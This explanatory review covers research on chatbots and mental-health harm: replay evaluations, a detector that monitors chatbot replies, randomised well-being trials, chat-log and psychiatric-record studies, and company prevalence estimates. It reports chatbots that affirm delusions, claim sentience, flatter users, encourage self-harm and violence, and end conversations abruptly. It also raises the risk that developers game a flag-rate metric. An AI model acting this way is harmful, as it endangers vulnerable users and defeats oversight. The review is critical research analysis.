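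The selection also affects comparisons with the original replies. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, its delusional score was 50.3%, against 86.2% for the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written. They had expected a drop because they had picked conversations in which the chatbot had behaved badly, and new replies to conversations picked this way tend to be less extreme. Differences between the API and the original app, such as memory of past conversations, may also have contributed. The fair baseline for GPT-5.4 is therefore 50.3%, and using 86.2% instead would roughly double its apparent improvement.

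The replay method could also overstate the risk from a newer model. Every history contains replies in which an earlier chatbot went along with the delusion, and a conversation with the newer model might never have reached that point.

Moore and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with more of the earlier conversation included. Its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when they added 350 earlier messages. Part of this rise may come from a change of sample, because the longer test could include only conversations with at least 350 earlier messages. The self-harm histories also come from just six people. The score covers every reply in a history where the user had expressed suicidal intent, including some that may not have needed another warning, so 41.1% is not the share of suicidal users whom the model would fail.

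A separate analysis supports the general finding. After adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, each additional 100 messages was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and a fall of about 4 points in discouraging harm. Morrin and colleagues describe similar deterioration in a 40-turn evaluation by OpenAI from October 2025, in which the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew longer. The October version was more stable, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem.

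### Monitoring replies in ordinary use

A test before release can cover only the situations its designers thought of or had transcripts for. Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft designed their detector to run continuously on a chatbot's replies to users, though so far they have reported results only for stored conversations. The detector looks for eight risk factors. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, a human life history, a physical body or emotions. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with the user whatever happens, or helps the user invade somebody's privacy.

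The detector works in two stages. Software first turns a reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple statistical classifier for each risk factor uses them to estimate how likely that factor is to be present. The researchers set the threshold low enough for the classifiers to catch at least 90% of real cases in a development set. Only replies that score above the threshold go to an LLM judge, which votes three times, and the detector flags those that get at least two positive votes.

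On human-labelled replies, the two-stage detector had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.76, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the judge alone. Its main advantage is that it calls the judge less often, with 97.1% fewer calls on the ordinary ChatGPT conversations in WildChat. All the detectors did poorly at detecting claims of emotion, perhaps because "I'm sorry to hear that" and "I miss you" are hard to separate by rule. A single annotator labelled the replies, so the figures measure agreement with one person's reading of the definitions.

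The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of the WildChat replies and 14.9% of 6,237 replies from DelusionEval. This tenfold difference is some evidence that the detector picks up behaviour that is common in harmful conversations. But Moore and colleagues chose the DelusionEval conversations partly because the chatbot claimed to be sentient or in love, and the two sets of replies came from different models. The comparison can't show that the risk factors cause harm, or even that they predict it among ordinary users.

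The 1.5% is also hard to reconcile with the 0.4% that the judge alone flagged on WildChat. The two-stage detector flags only replies that the judge also considers positive, so it should flag no more than the judge alone, apart from random variation between votes. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, and with so few cases, even a few false alarms would change the rate a lot.

Fiction also makes detection harder. On conversations with the companion app Replika, the judge alone flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Most of these contained stage directions, such as a hug described between asterisks. The detector grades only the chatbot's replies, which protects users' privacy, but the user's message may be what shows that a hug is part of a game. For delusions, the most important omission is that endorsing one is not among the eight risk factors, so a reply that calmly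 confirmed a user's belief that the neighbours were spying could go unflagged.

Akpinar and colleagues propose looking for repeated flags, and the flags did cluster in DelusionEval. After a reply in which the chatbot asked the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do the same. The behaviour may have been escalating, but clustering would also appear if a few conversations were full of such pleas and the rest had none, even if the rate within each conversation never changed.

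Some changes in a chatbot's behaviour are too gradual to detect by flagging individual replies. *When Chatbots Accommodate* analysed weekly conversations between 110 people and a GPT-4.1 chatbot over four weeks. An LLM judge classified the users' messages by type of vulnerability and the chatbot's replies by type of response. Over the four weeks, the chatbot asked distressed users progressively fewer follow-up questions. When the source of distress was internal, it also set boundaries or referred users elsewhere more often. The judge identified only about a third of the replies that human coders classed as boundaries, pushback or referrals, so the finding about questions is more reliable. Neither finding shows whether users were worse off in the fourth week than in the first.

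### What a transcript cannot show

Morrin and colleagues argue that no analysis of text alone can answer that question. Two people can write much the same words while one is calm and open to doubt and the other is agitated and certain. Psychiatrists also know that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others whose talk is far removed from reality may be no danger to anyone. And a user may lose sleep, withdraw from friends or think about little except the chatbot even if a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any of its replies.

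Morrin and colleagues also propose measuring the user. After a short conversation, researchers could ask how certain the user feels about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Later, researchers could ask how the user slept and what they did. For severe cases, Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected episodes and patients to donate transcripts. With consent, researchers could link these transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They could then test whether a pattern in the text comes before a change in the user.

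Akpinar and colleagues accept most of this. They argue that a company monitoring its chatbot has the replies but not the user's sleep or medical history, so it should measure what it can and not call the result harm. They treat detecting risk factors as a separate layer and leave its construct validity, meaning whether the detected behaviours hurt people, to studies that follow users over time.

The reply addresses the objection that the monitoring confuses text with harm, but the monitoring's value then depends on whether the eight behaviours predict harm, which studies have yet to establish. If they do, a company could use a rising flag rate as an early warning; otherwise, it could reduce the rate to zero without helping anyone. Developers who aim for a low score could even make matters worse, for example by training a chatbot to end any conversation that might produce a flag.

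Chatbots commonly end conversations abruptly as a safety measure, but existing tests rate this inconsistently. In one scenario from *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a user described shoving their father into a table, after which he went quiet. Meta's Llama replied only that it could not help, and the judge rated this neutral. In hundreds of other exchanges, the judge rated much the same reply as making matters worse. Morrin and colleagues point out that patients tend to do worse when psychotherapy ends prematurely, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that a chatbot's refusal is harmful. They suggest testing this with supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending such conversations and track what happens to the users, as randomised trials have begun to do for chatbot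 use in general.

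## What do controlled trials show about users' well-being?

In trials so far, a few weeks of ordinary chatbot use has had little effect on the average person's well-being. Therapy chatbots have reduced symptoms of depression, and people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely. None of these trials was large enough to detect a rare harm.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether each person talks to a chatbot or keeps a diary. People who are already lonely, or about to lose a job, should then end up in both groups in similar numbers. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the assigned activity is the likely cause.

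Random assignment supports conclusions only about the conditions that researchers compare. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of talking to Replika with playing games. Other trials compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether using either is better than using none. Random assignment also doesn't establish the effect of anything participants choose for themselves, such as how long they chat.

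Most of the trials measure their outcomes with short questionnaires.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | Feeling isolated, however much company the person has |
| Social contact | Lubben Social Network Scale | More contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9 | Distress at being apart from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it |
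| Problematic use | PCUS | Excessive or compulsive use that damages other parts of life |
| Depression and anxiety | PHQ-2 and GAD-2 | More frequent symptoms; 3 or above suggests a clinical problem |
| General well-being | WHO-5 | Better mood and more energy |

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with GPT-4o. They had to use it for at least five minutes a day and averaged 5.3 minutes.

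The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person a type of conversation: a set personal topic each day (such as what the participant was grateful for), a set impersonal topic, or a free choice. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it caused these changes. They mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

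In this first version of the paper, the voice groups were slightly less lonely than the text group (coefficients of −0.04 for the neutral voice and −0.03 for the engaging one) and less emotionally dependent (−0.07 and −0.11). People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those free to choose their topics (0.03) but less dependent (−0.06). These differences are small on scales of 1 to 4 for loneliness and 1 to 5 for dependence.

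They are also unreliable because the researchers adjusted them for time spent with the chatbot, which the assignment had changed. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, and people with text averaged 4.4. Comparing a voice user and a text user who both spent six minutes therefore pairs a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user, which undoes some of the balance created by random assignment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a later version of the paper, reports in its abstract no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

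### Why the link with heavier use is not causal

Both versions found that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes. In the first, heavier users were lonelier (coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT "might be making its most loyal users lonelier".

The trial by Fang and colleagues can't show that heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. Suppose a participant's partner moves out in the second week, and she becomes lonelier and talks to the chatbot more. Her data would strengthen the link between heavy use and loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on her or comforted her. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that would not account for a break-up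 that came later.

The link with problematic use is partly a result of how it was measured, since the questionnaire asks about excessive use. Participants first answered the questions on dependence and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, so there are no scores from before the trial.

Fang told reporters that the researchers were wary of people overinterpreting the finding about heavier use, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*. A better test would randomly assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour. This trial came closest with the engaging voice, which led people to spend nearly two minutes more a day than text did. The later version reported no significant harm from the engaging voice, but two minutes is too small a difference to reveal much.

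Longer studies without random assignment have the same weakness. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes one that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year. Higher chatbot use predicted greater loneliness later, and loneliness predicted higher chatbot use about as strongly. Dunigan Folk, one of the researchers, cautioned against calling this a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could cause both. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companions on Character.AI to lower well-being, but only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey about a year later.

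### Twenty minutes of advice

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether a single conversation about a personal problem benefits the user. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. In some groups the model was instructed to stress safety, in some it was instructed to give concrete steps, and in some it was given personal details about the user. A ninth group talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests for comparison. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

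By then, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the hobby group, where the model also offered suggestions, 59.5% said the same. People were no less likely to follow advice with serious consequences than trivial advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers.

Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups scored slightly lower than the hobby group, by 0.09, on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Neither kind of conversation had a lasting benefit. Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, but this was equally true of people who followed advice about a hobby. People who followed either kind of advice may have been more willing to make changes in their lives.

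The trial is reassuring about ordinary advice from GPT-4o, but a second model checked every reply and replaced any it considered harmful. A later review found that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one.

### A month with a friendlier chatbot

A single conversation may not affect anyone for long. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Meta's Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model warmer or colder in five steps by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal calculations. At the warm end it joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own, while at the cold end it was formal and distant. They also randomly assigned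 people to discuss either their own emotional lives or British politics.

After a month, the people with warm models were no better or worse off than those with cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary), with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social contact, was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. Both intervals are narrow, so a large average effect of warmth is unlikely. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

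Warm models made people more attached. On a 100-point scale, their users were six points sadder when each week's conversations ended and about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. People also found warm models more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth.

Kirk and colleagues looked for people who wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimated that a warm model produced one extra case for every 23 people who used it instead of a cold one. The pattern is based on trends in people's ratings and is not a diagnosis, so someone who reported slightly more sadness each Friday and slightly more boredom each day could fit it without being harmed.

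### Strangers, diaries and two weeks without AI

Companion chatbots can ease loneliness for a short time. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, in which companion chatbots reduced momentary loneliness over a day and over a week. That reduction alone doesn't show whether they work as well as human company.

*Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, students in one group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, those in a second chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and those in a third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% in the first group and by about 2% in each of the others, according to 404 Media. The researchers had expected the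 chatbot to do about as well as the fellow student, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot did not increase loneliness on average, but students who used it instead of texting a fellow student would have missed the larger drop in loneliness.

In a trial that ran from May to July 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not company.

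Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. There was no significant effect on mood or broader well-being. Some participants wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked AI for, such as a recipe.

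This is the most direct evidence that ordinary chatbot use makes people lonelier, but it is not strong. Participants knew which group they were in, and may have expected a long break to do them good. In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this difference. They had planned the trial to detect an effect of 0.3, three times as large as the one they found, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

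People who used ChatGPT for more hours a day did not benefit more from stopping, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra hour makes people lonelier. The benefit was greater for people who had held an account for longer.

### Therapy chatbots

Chatbots designed to treat mental health problems have better results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combines trials of chatbots that teach cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, the chatbots reduced depression symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations more than the comparison conditions did. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up with milder symptoms than about 66% of the comparison group. Eight studies of anxiety showed no significant benefit.

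*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes another analysis, of 18 studies with 3,477 participants, which found a smaller benefit for depression (0.26) and a modest one for anxiety (0.19). In a trial by Heinz and colleagues, which *The Digital Mirror* also discusses, 210 people with mental health problems either used a generative therapy chatbot for a month or joined a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the chatbot group.

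The comparison groups may explain part of these benefits. Five of the 18 studies used a waiting list and two used no treatment, so the chatbot users could expect to improve while the others knew they were getting nothing. A chatbot can look effective against a waiting list and still do no better than a diary, as Sam did with the students. A chatbot that works better than a waiting list is still useful to people who would otherwise have to wait.

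These results are consistent with the trials of general chatbots, because people with symptoms have more room to improve than the general public, and a course of exercises is a different treatment from a chat. Few trials compare the two kinds of chatbot directly. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared them in a pilot that divided 185 adults among a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and no chatbot. With about 60 people in each group, a trial can reliably detect only differences of at least about half a standard deviation, which is more than the average benefit in either analysis.

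### Why a trial of 1,000 people misses rare harms

Suppose a month of chatbot use causes a severe psychological crisis in one user in 10,000. If a trial gave 1,000 people a chatbot for a month, the expected number of crises would be 0.1, and the chance of seeing none would be about 90% (0.9999^1,000). Yet among 800 million users, the number that Luettgau and colleagues cite, the same risk would mean 80,000 crises.

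A trial of 1,000 people that finds no cases doesn't rule out a much higher risk either. If the true rate were three in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example, the trial would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. By the usual statistical standard, finding no cases shows only that the rate is probably below three in 1,000.

Crises also happen to people who do not use chatbots, so researchers need a comparison group. If one in 10,000 people had a crisis without using a chatbot and two in 10,000 had one while using it, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers who study these crises therefore rely on clinical records and reports from users.

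### How an average of zero can hide harm

Even a fairly common harm may not show up in an average. If 1,000 chatbot users rate their well-being out of 100, and 950 of them gain one point while 50 lose 19, the average change is zero, although one person in 20 is much worse off.

Luettgau and colleagues checked for this by counting the people whose depression or anxiety scores rose by at least two points or crossed the clinical threshold. About 6% to 8% of each group did, including the hobby group. Some people get worse over any few weeks, so without the comparison these figures might have looked like harm from the advice. The hobby group had only about 250 people, so the study could have missed a real difference of three percentage points. Any harm that both kinds of conversation caused would also not have appeared as a difference between the groups.

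Harm can also go undetected when participants drop out. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the MIT and OpenAI trial recruited 2,539 people and that 981 completed it. Anyone who left because the conversations upset them would be missing from the results.

Trials may not include the people at greatest risk. The two large British trials recruited adults from the general population, so they cannot show effects on children, and they were not designed to study people in a mental health crisis. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single short conversation partly for ethical and safety reasons. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many who depended on it most.

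## How common are severe psychological crises linked to chatbots?

Nobody knows how many severe psychological crises chatbots cause. Doctors at a large American medical centre linked chatbot use to psychosis in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients. This count leaves out patients who never mentioned a chatbot to their doctor. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, but that figure includes people who were suicidal before they used ChatGPT. Trials of one or two thousand people are too small to count such rare events, so researchers rely on chat logs, medical records and the companies' own data.

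### Nineteen people who reported harm

The most detailed study of these crises is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a Stanford-led analysis of 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people. Some volunteered through a survey run from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred a few. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

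The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as express suicidal thoughts or claim to be sentient. A Gemini model then applied the codes to all the logs. On average, 15.5% of a participant's messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. Each participant counts equally in these averages, whether their log held 125 messages or 121,415. The sentience figure is more reliable. When people checked 20 messages for each code, they agreed with 13 of Gemini's 14 sentience flags but only eight of its 12 delusion flags.

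Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. The paper also gives 17% for encouragement, which may be a mistake, since it matches the rounded rate for discouragement.

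The figures for encouragement are uncertain because the researchers did not check all the chatbot's replies by hand. In the 20-message checks, people agreed with only three of ten flags for encouraging violence and three of ten for encouraging self-harm. The cases also come from very few people. Three participants sent five or more of the suicidal messages, and two sent five or more of the violent ones. Some replies clearly did encourage harm, though. When one user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend, the chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to burn them, do it with her beside him.

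None of these percentages applies to chatbot users in general, because the participants had all reported harm and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The researchers can use this sample to describe harmful conversations, but not to estimate how common they are. They also had no logs from heavy users who came to no harm, so they can't tell whether chatbots claim sentience more often in harmful conversations than in other long ones.

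Adding up published cases would not give a reliable count of patients. Some of the 19 had already appeared in news stories, so a combined list could count them twice. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review that assembles published reports, also includes entries that are not patients among its numbered cases. Its "Case 21" is a letter from experts, and its "Case 22" is a review of earlier research.

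### What psychiatric records can count

Medical records at least cover a known number of patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, and two colleagues searched the records of 53,974 people treated by psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

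The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed disagreements, and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11 of them, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

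The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but the true rate of harm among psychiatric patients could be higher or lower. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and ChatGPT was the only brand among the search terms, so the search may have missed cases. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". The count might also include patients who would have got worse anyway, because the researchers included anyone whose chatbot use had potentially contributed to their symptoms. Mentions of chatbots in the notes rose over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

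The American figure comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where researchers examined records from December 2022 to April 2026. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports that they searched 578,058 records for words related to AI, narrowed the results to patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read the records of the 73 who remained. They judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis in 28 of these patients. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, and 17 used chatbots for everyday purposes.

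Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms in 64% of the 28 linked cases and to be the object of the delusion in 21%. According to Lee, it seemed to set off new symptoms in only three patients. About 61% of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 everyday users.

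Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. This is weak evidence against that model in particular, because over the same period chatbots gained users and doctors heard more about the problem. More than half of the study period also fell after the release.

The 28 patients are 0.013% of those treated, and the 11 Danish patients with delusions are 0.020%. The similarity offers little reassurance because both counts depend on what patients happened to mention and what doctors wrote down. The Vanderbilt team also looked only for psychosis, so its figure excludes people who became suicidal without it.

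### What companies can count

AI companies can examine conversations that doctors never hear about. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how common three kinds of sign are, and some users show more than one.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
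| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these shares into numbers of people. With 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 1.2 million would show signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) put weekly users at more than a billion. The same shares of a billion users would be 700,000 and 1.5 million people, but the shares date from October 2025, when OpenAI warned that they could change materially as its methods and users changed.

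These are counts of people who show signs of distress, whatever the cause. A man who becomes suicidal after losing his job and tells ChatGPT about it is included in the 0.15% whether the reply helps him, makes him feel worse or has no effect. The figure is useful for estimating how many people need a good response, but not how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

No one can convert a weekly share into a yearly one without knowing how often the same people reappear. The yearly share of users showing signs of suicidal intent would be 0.15% if the same people showed them every week, and 7.8% if different people did each week. The weekly figure of 0.07% for psychosis or mania matches the Danish figure only by coincidence, because the Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes suggested possible harm over almost three years.

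Anthropic's data come closer to measuring harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or gave fabricated information. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

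These are shares of conversations, so a person who discusses the same conspiracy in 50 chats counts 50 times. Distorted beliefs are also a much broader category than psychosis, and can include a mistaken idea about what an ex-partner feels. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for adopted beliefs and regretted actions are probably too low, because many users never return to report what happened. Classification errors could instead make the figures too high. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so many moderate conversations could still have been counted as severe.

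Between late 2024 and late 2025, a growing share of conversations in a separate set, which users had sent as feedback, showed moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, judgments or actions. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The models may have changed, or different kinds of people may have started sending feedback.

### Why most flags for a rare condition can be false

When a condition is rare, even a good detector can flag more people without it than with it. The detector's performance depends on its sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, the share of people without the condition that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 0.15% of 100,000 users show signs of suicidal intent, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

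| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Signs absent | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags (12%) are correct. The detector flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

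If researchers know how often the detector errs, they can correct for it:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.01134 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), which gives 0.0015, or 0.15%. But small errors in the specificity can change the answer a lot. The table shows how the estimate changes if the detector flags the same 1.134% of users but researchers assume slightly different values.

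| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence | People among 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 98.8% | −0.07% | Impossible |
| 98.9% | 0.04% | About 0.3 million |
| 99.0% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 99.1% | 0.26% | About 2.1 million |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in specificity can raise or lower the estimate by three-quarters. To measure a specificity of about 99% that precisely, with 95% confidence, people would have to label roughly 38,000 cases without the condition. The researchers who studied the 19 chat logs labelled 560 messages across all their codes. Among the messages drawn at random, people agreed with 19 of Gemini's 49 flags (39%), even though those logs were full of the behaviour Gemini was meant to detect.

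OpenAI's article does not report the sensitivity or specificity of its detectors, or whether the published shares are corrected for detection errors. If 0.15% is simply the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.85%, because a less specific detector would wrongly flag more than 0.15% of users. The true share could still be much lower. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 0.15% of users if only 0.05% really showed the signs.

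Human reviewers can remove false alarms by checking the flagged cases, as the chat-log researchers did for suicidal and violent messages. Missed cases are harder to find. In the example, the detector does not flag 98,866 people, and 15 of them, or about one in 6,600, are missed cases. Reviewers could easily check several thousand unflagged users and find none.

### What a causal estimate would need

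An accurate count of people in crisis would not show how many crises chatbots had caused unless researchers also knew how many would have happened anyway. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, that would be 240,000 people a year among 800 million weekly users, or about 4,600 a week. Almost all of them would have used a chatbot within days of becoming ill, because they used one every week.

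To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers could ask patients with a first episode of psychosis about their earlier chatbot use, and ask the same questions of people of similar age and background who had not become ill. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health range from roughly 25% to 50%. Finding that 40% of patients had done so would therefore be hard to interpret without a comparison group. If 60% of patients and 40% of the comparison group had done so, the odds of such use would be 2.25 times as high among the patients.

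The illness might still have led to the chatbot use. Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, so someone who has stopped sleeping and begun to suspect the neighbours may spend hours with a chatbot. Sheffield thinks the chatbot can then make the psychosis worse. That is plausible, but a simple comparison of patients with healthy people could not separate the two effects.

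To tell which came first, researchers would need to know when heavy chatbot use began and when the first symptoms appeared, which may be months before the patient sees a doctor. Linking AI companies' dated conversations to hospitals' dated diagnoses, with users' consent, would help establish the order. The linked records would also have to include people who stayed well. Otherwise they would have the same weakness as the 19 chat logs, despite containing more medical detail.

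Other causes complicate individual cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. The doctors call for studies that follow whole populations over time. According to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard also wants more case reports because clinicians, unlike journalists, can examine patients.

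Changes to chatbots may offer a better test. If a company replaced a sycophantic model on a known date, researchers could compare the rate of crises before and after that date, both among its users and among users of a chatbot that had not changed. If the rate fell only in the first group, the fall would be hard to explain by people turning to chatbots because they were already ill.

### Is "AI psychosis" a new condition?

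"AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, treats "AI-associated psychosis" as a descriptive term for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during chatbot use. The researchers who studied the 19 logs prefer "AI delusions", because a delusion is only one symptom of psychosis. Nine participants' logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light. A person can hold such a belief without any other sign of psychosis, and the researchers had no diagnoses to show which participants were psychotic.

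The main argument against a new condition is that delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* cites a 1919 paper about patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI without any recorded use of it fit the same pattern. So do the patients whose existing symptoms the chatbot amplified, because psychiatrists already recognise their illness.

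The counterargument is that a chatbot, unlike a radio or an imagined machine, replies to the user. *The Parallel Consultation* describes an "amplification spiral", proposed by Augustin and colleagues, in which a chatbot echoes the user's language, tailors its replies to them and agrees with them, so that it helps build the delusion as well as failing to correct it. This may well be a new way for psychosis to get worse, but that would not necessarily make it a new illness.

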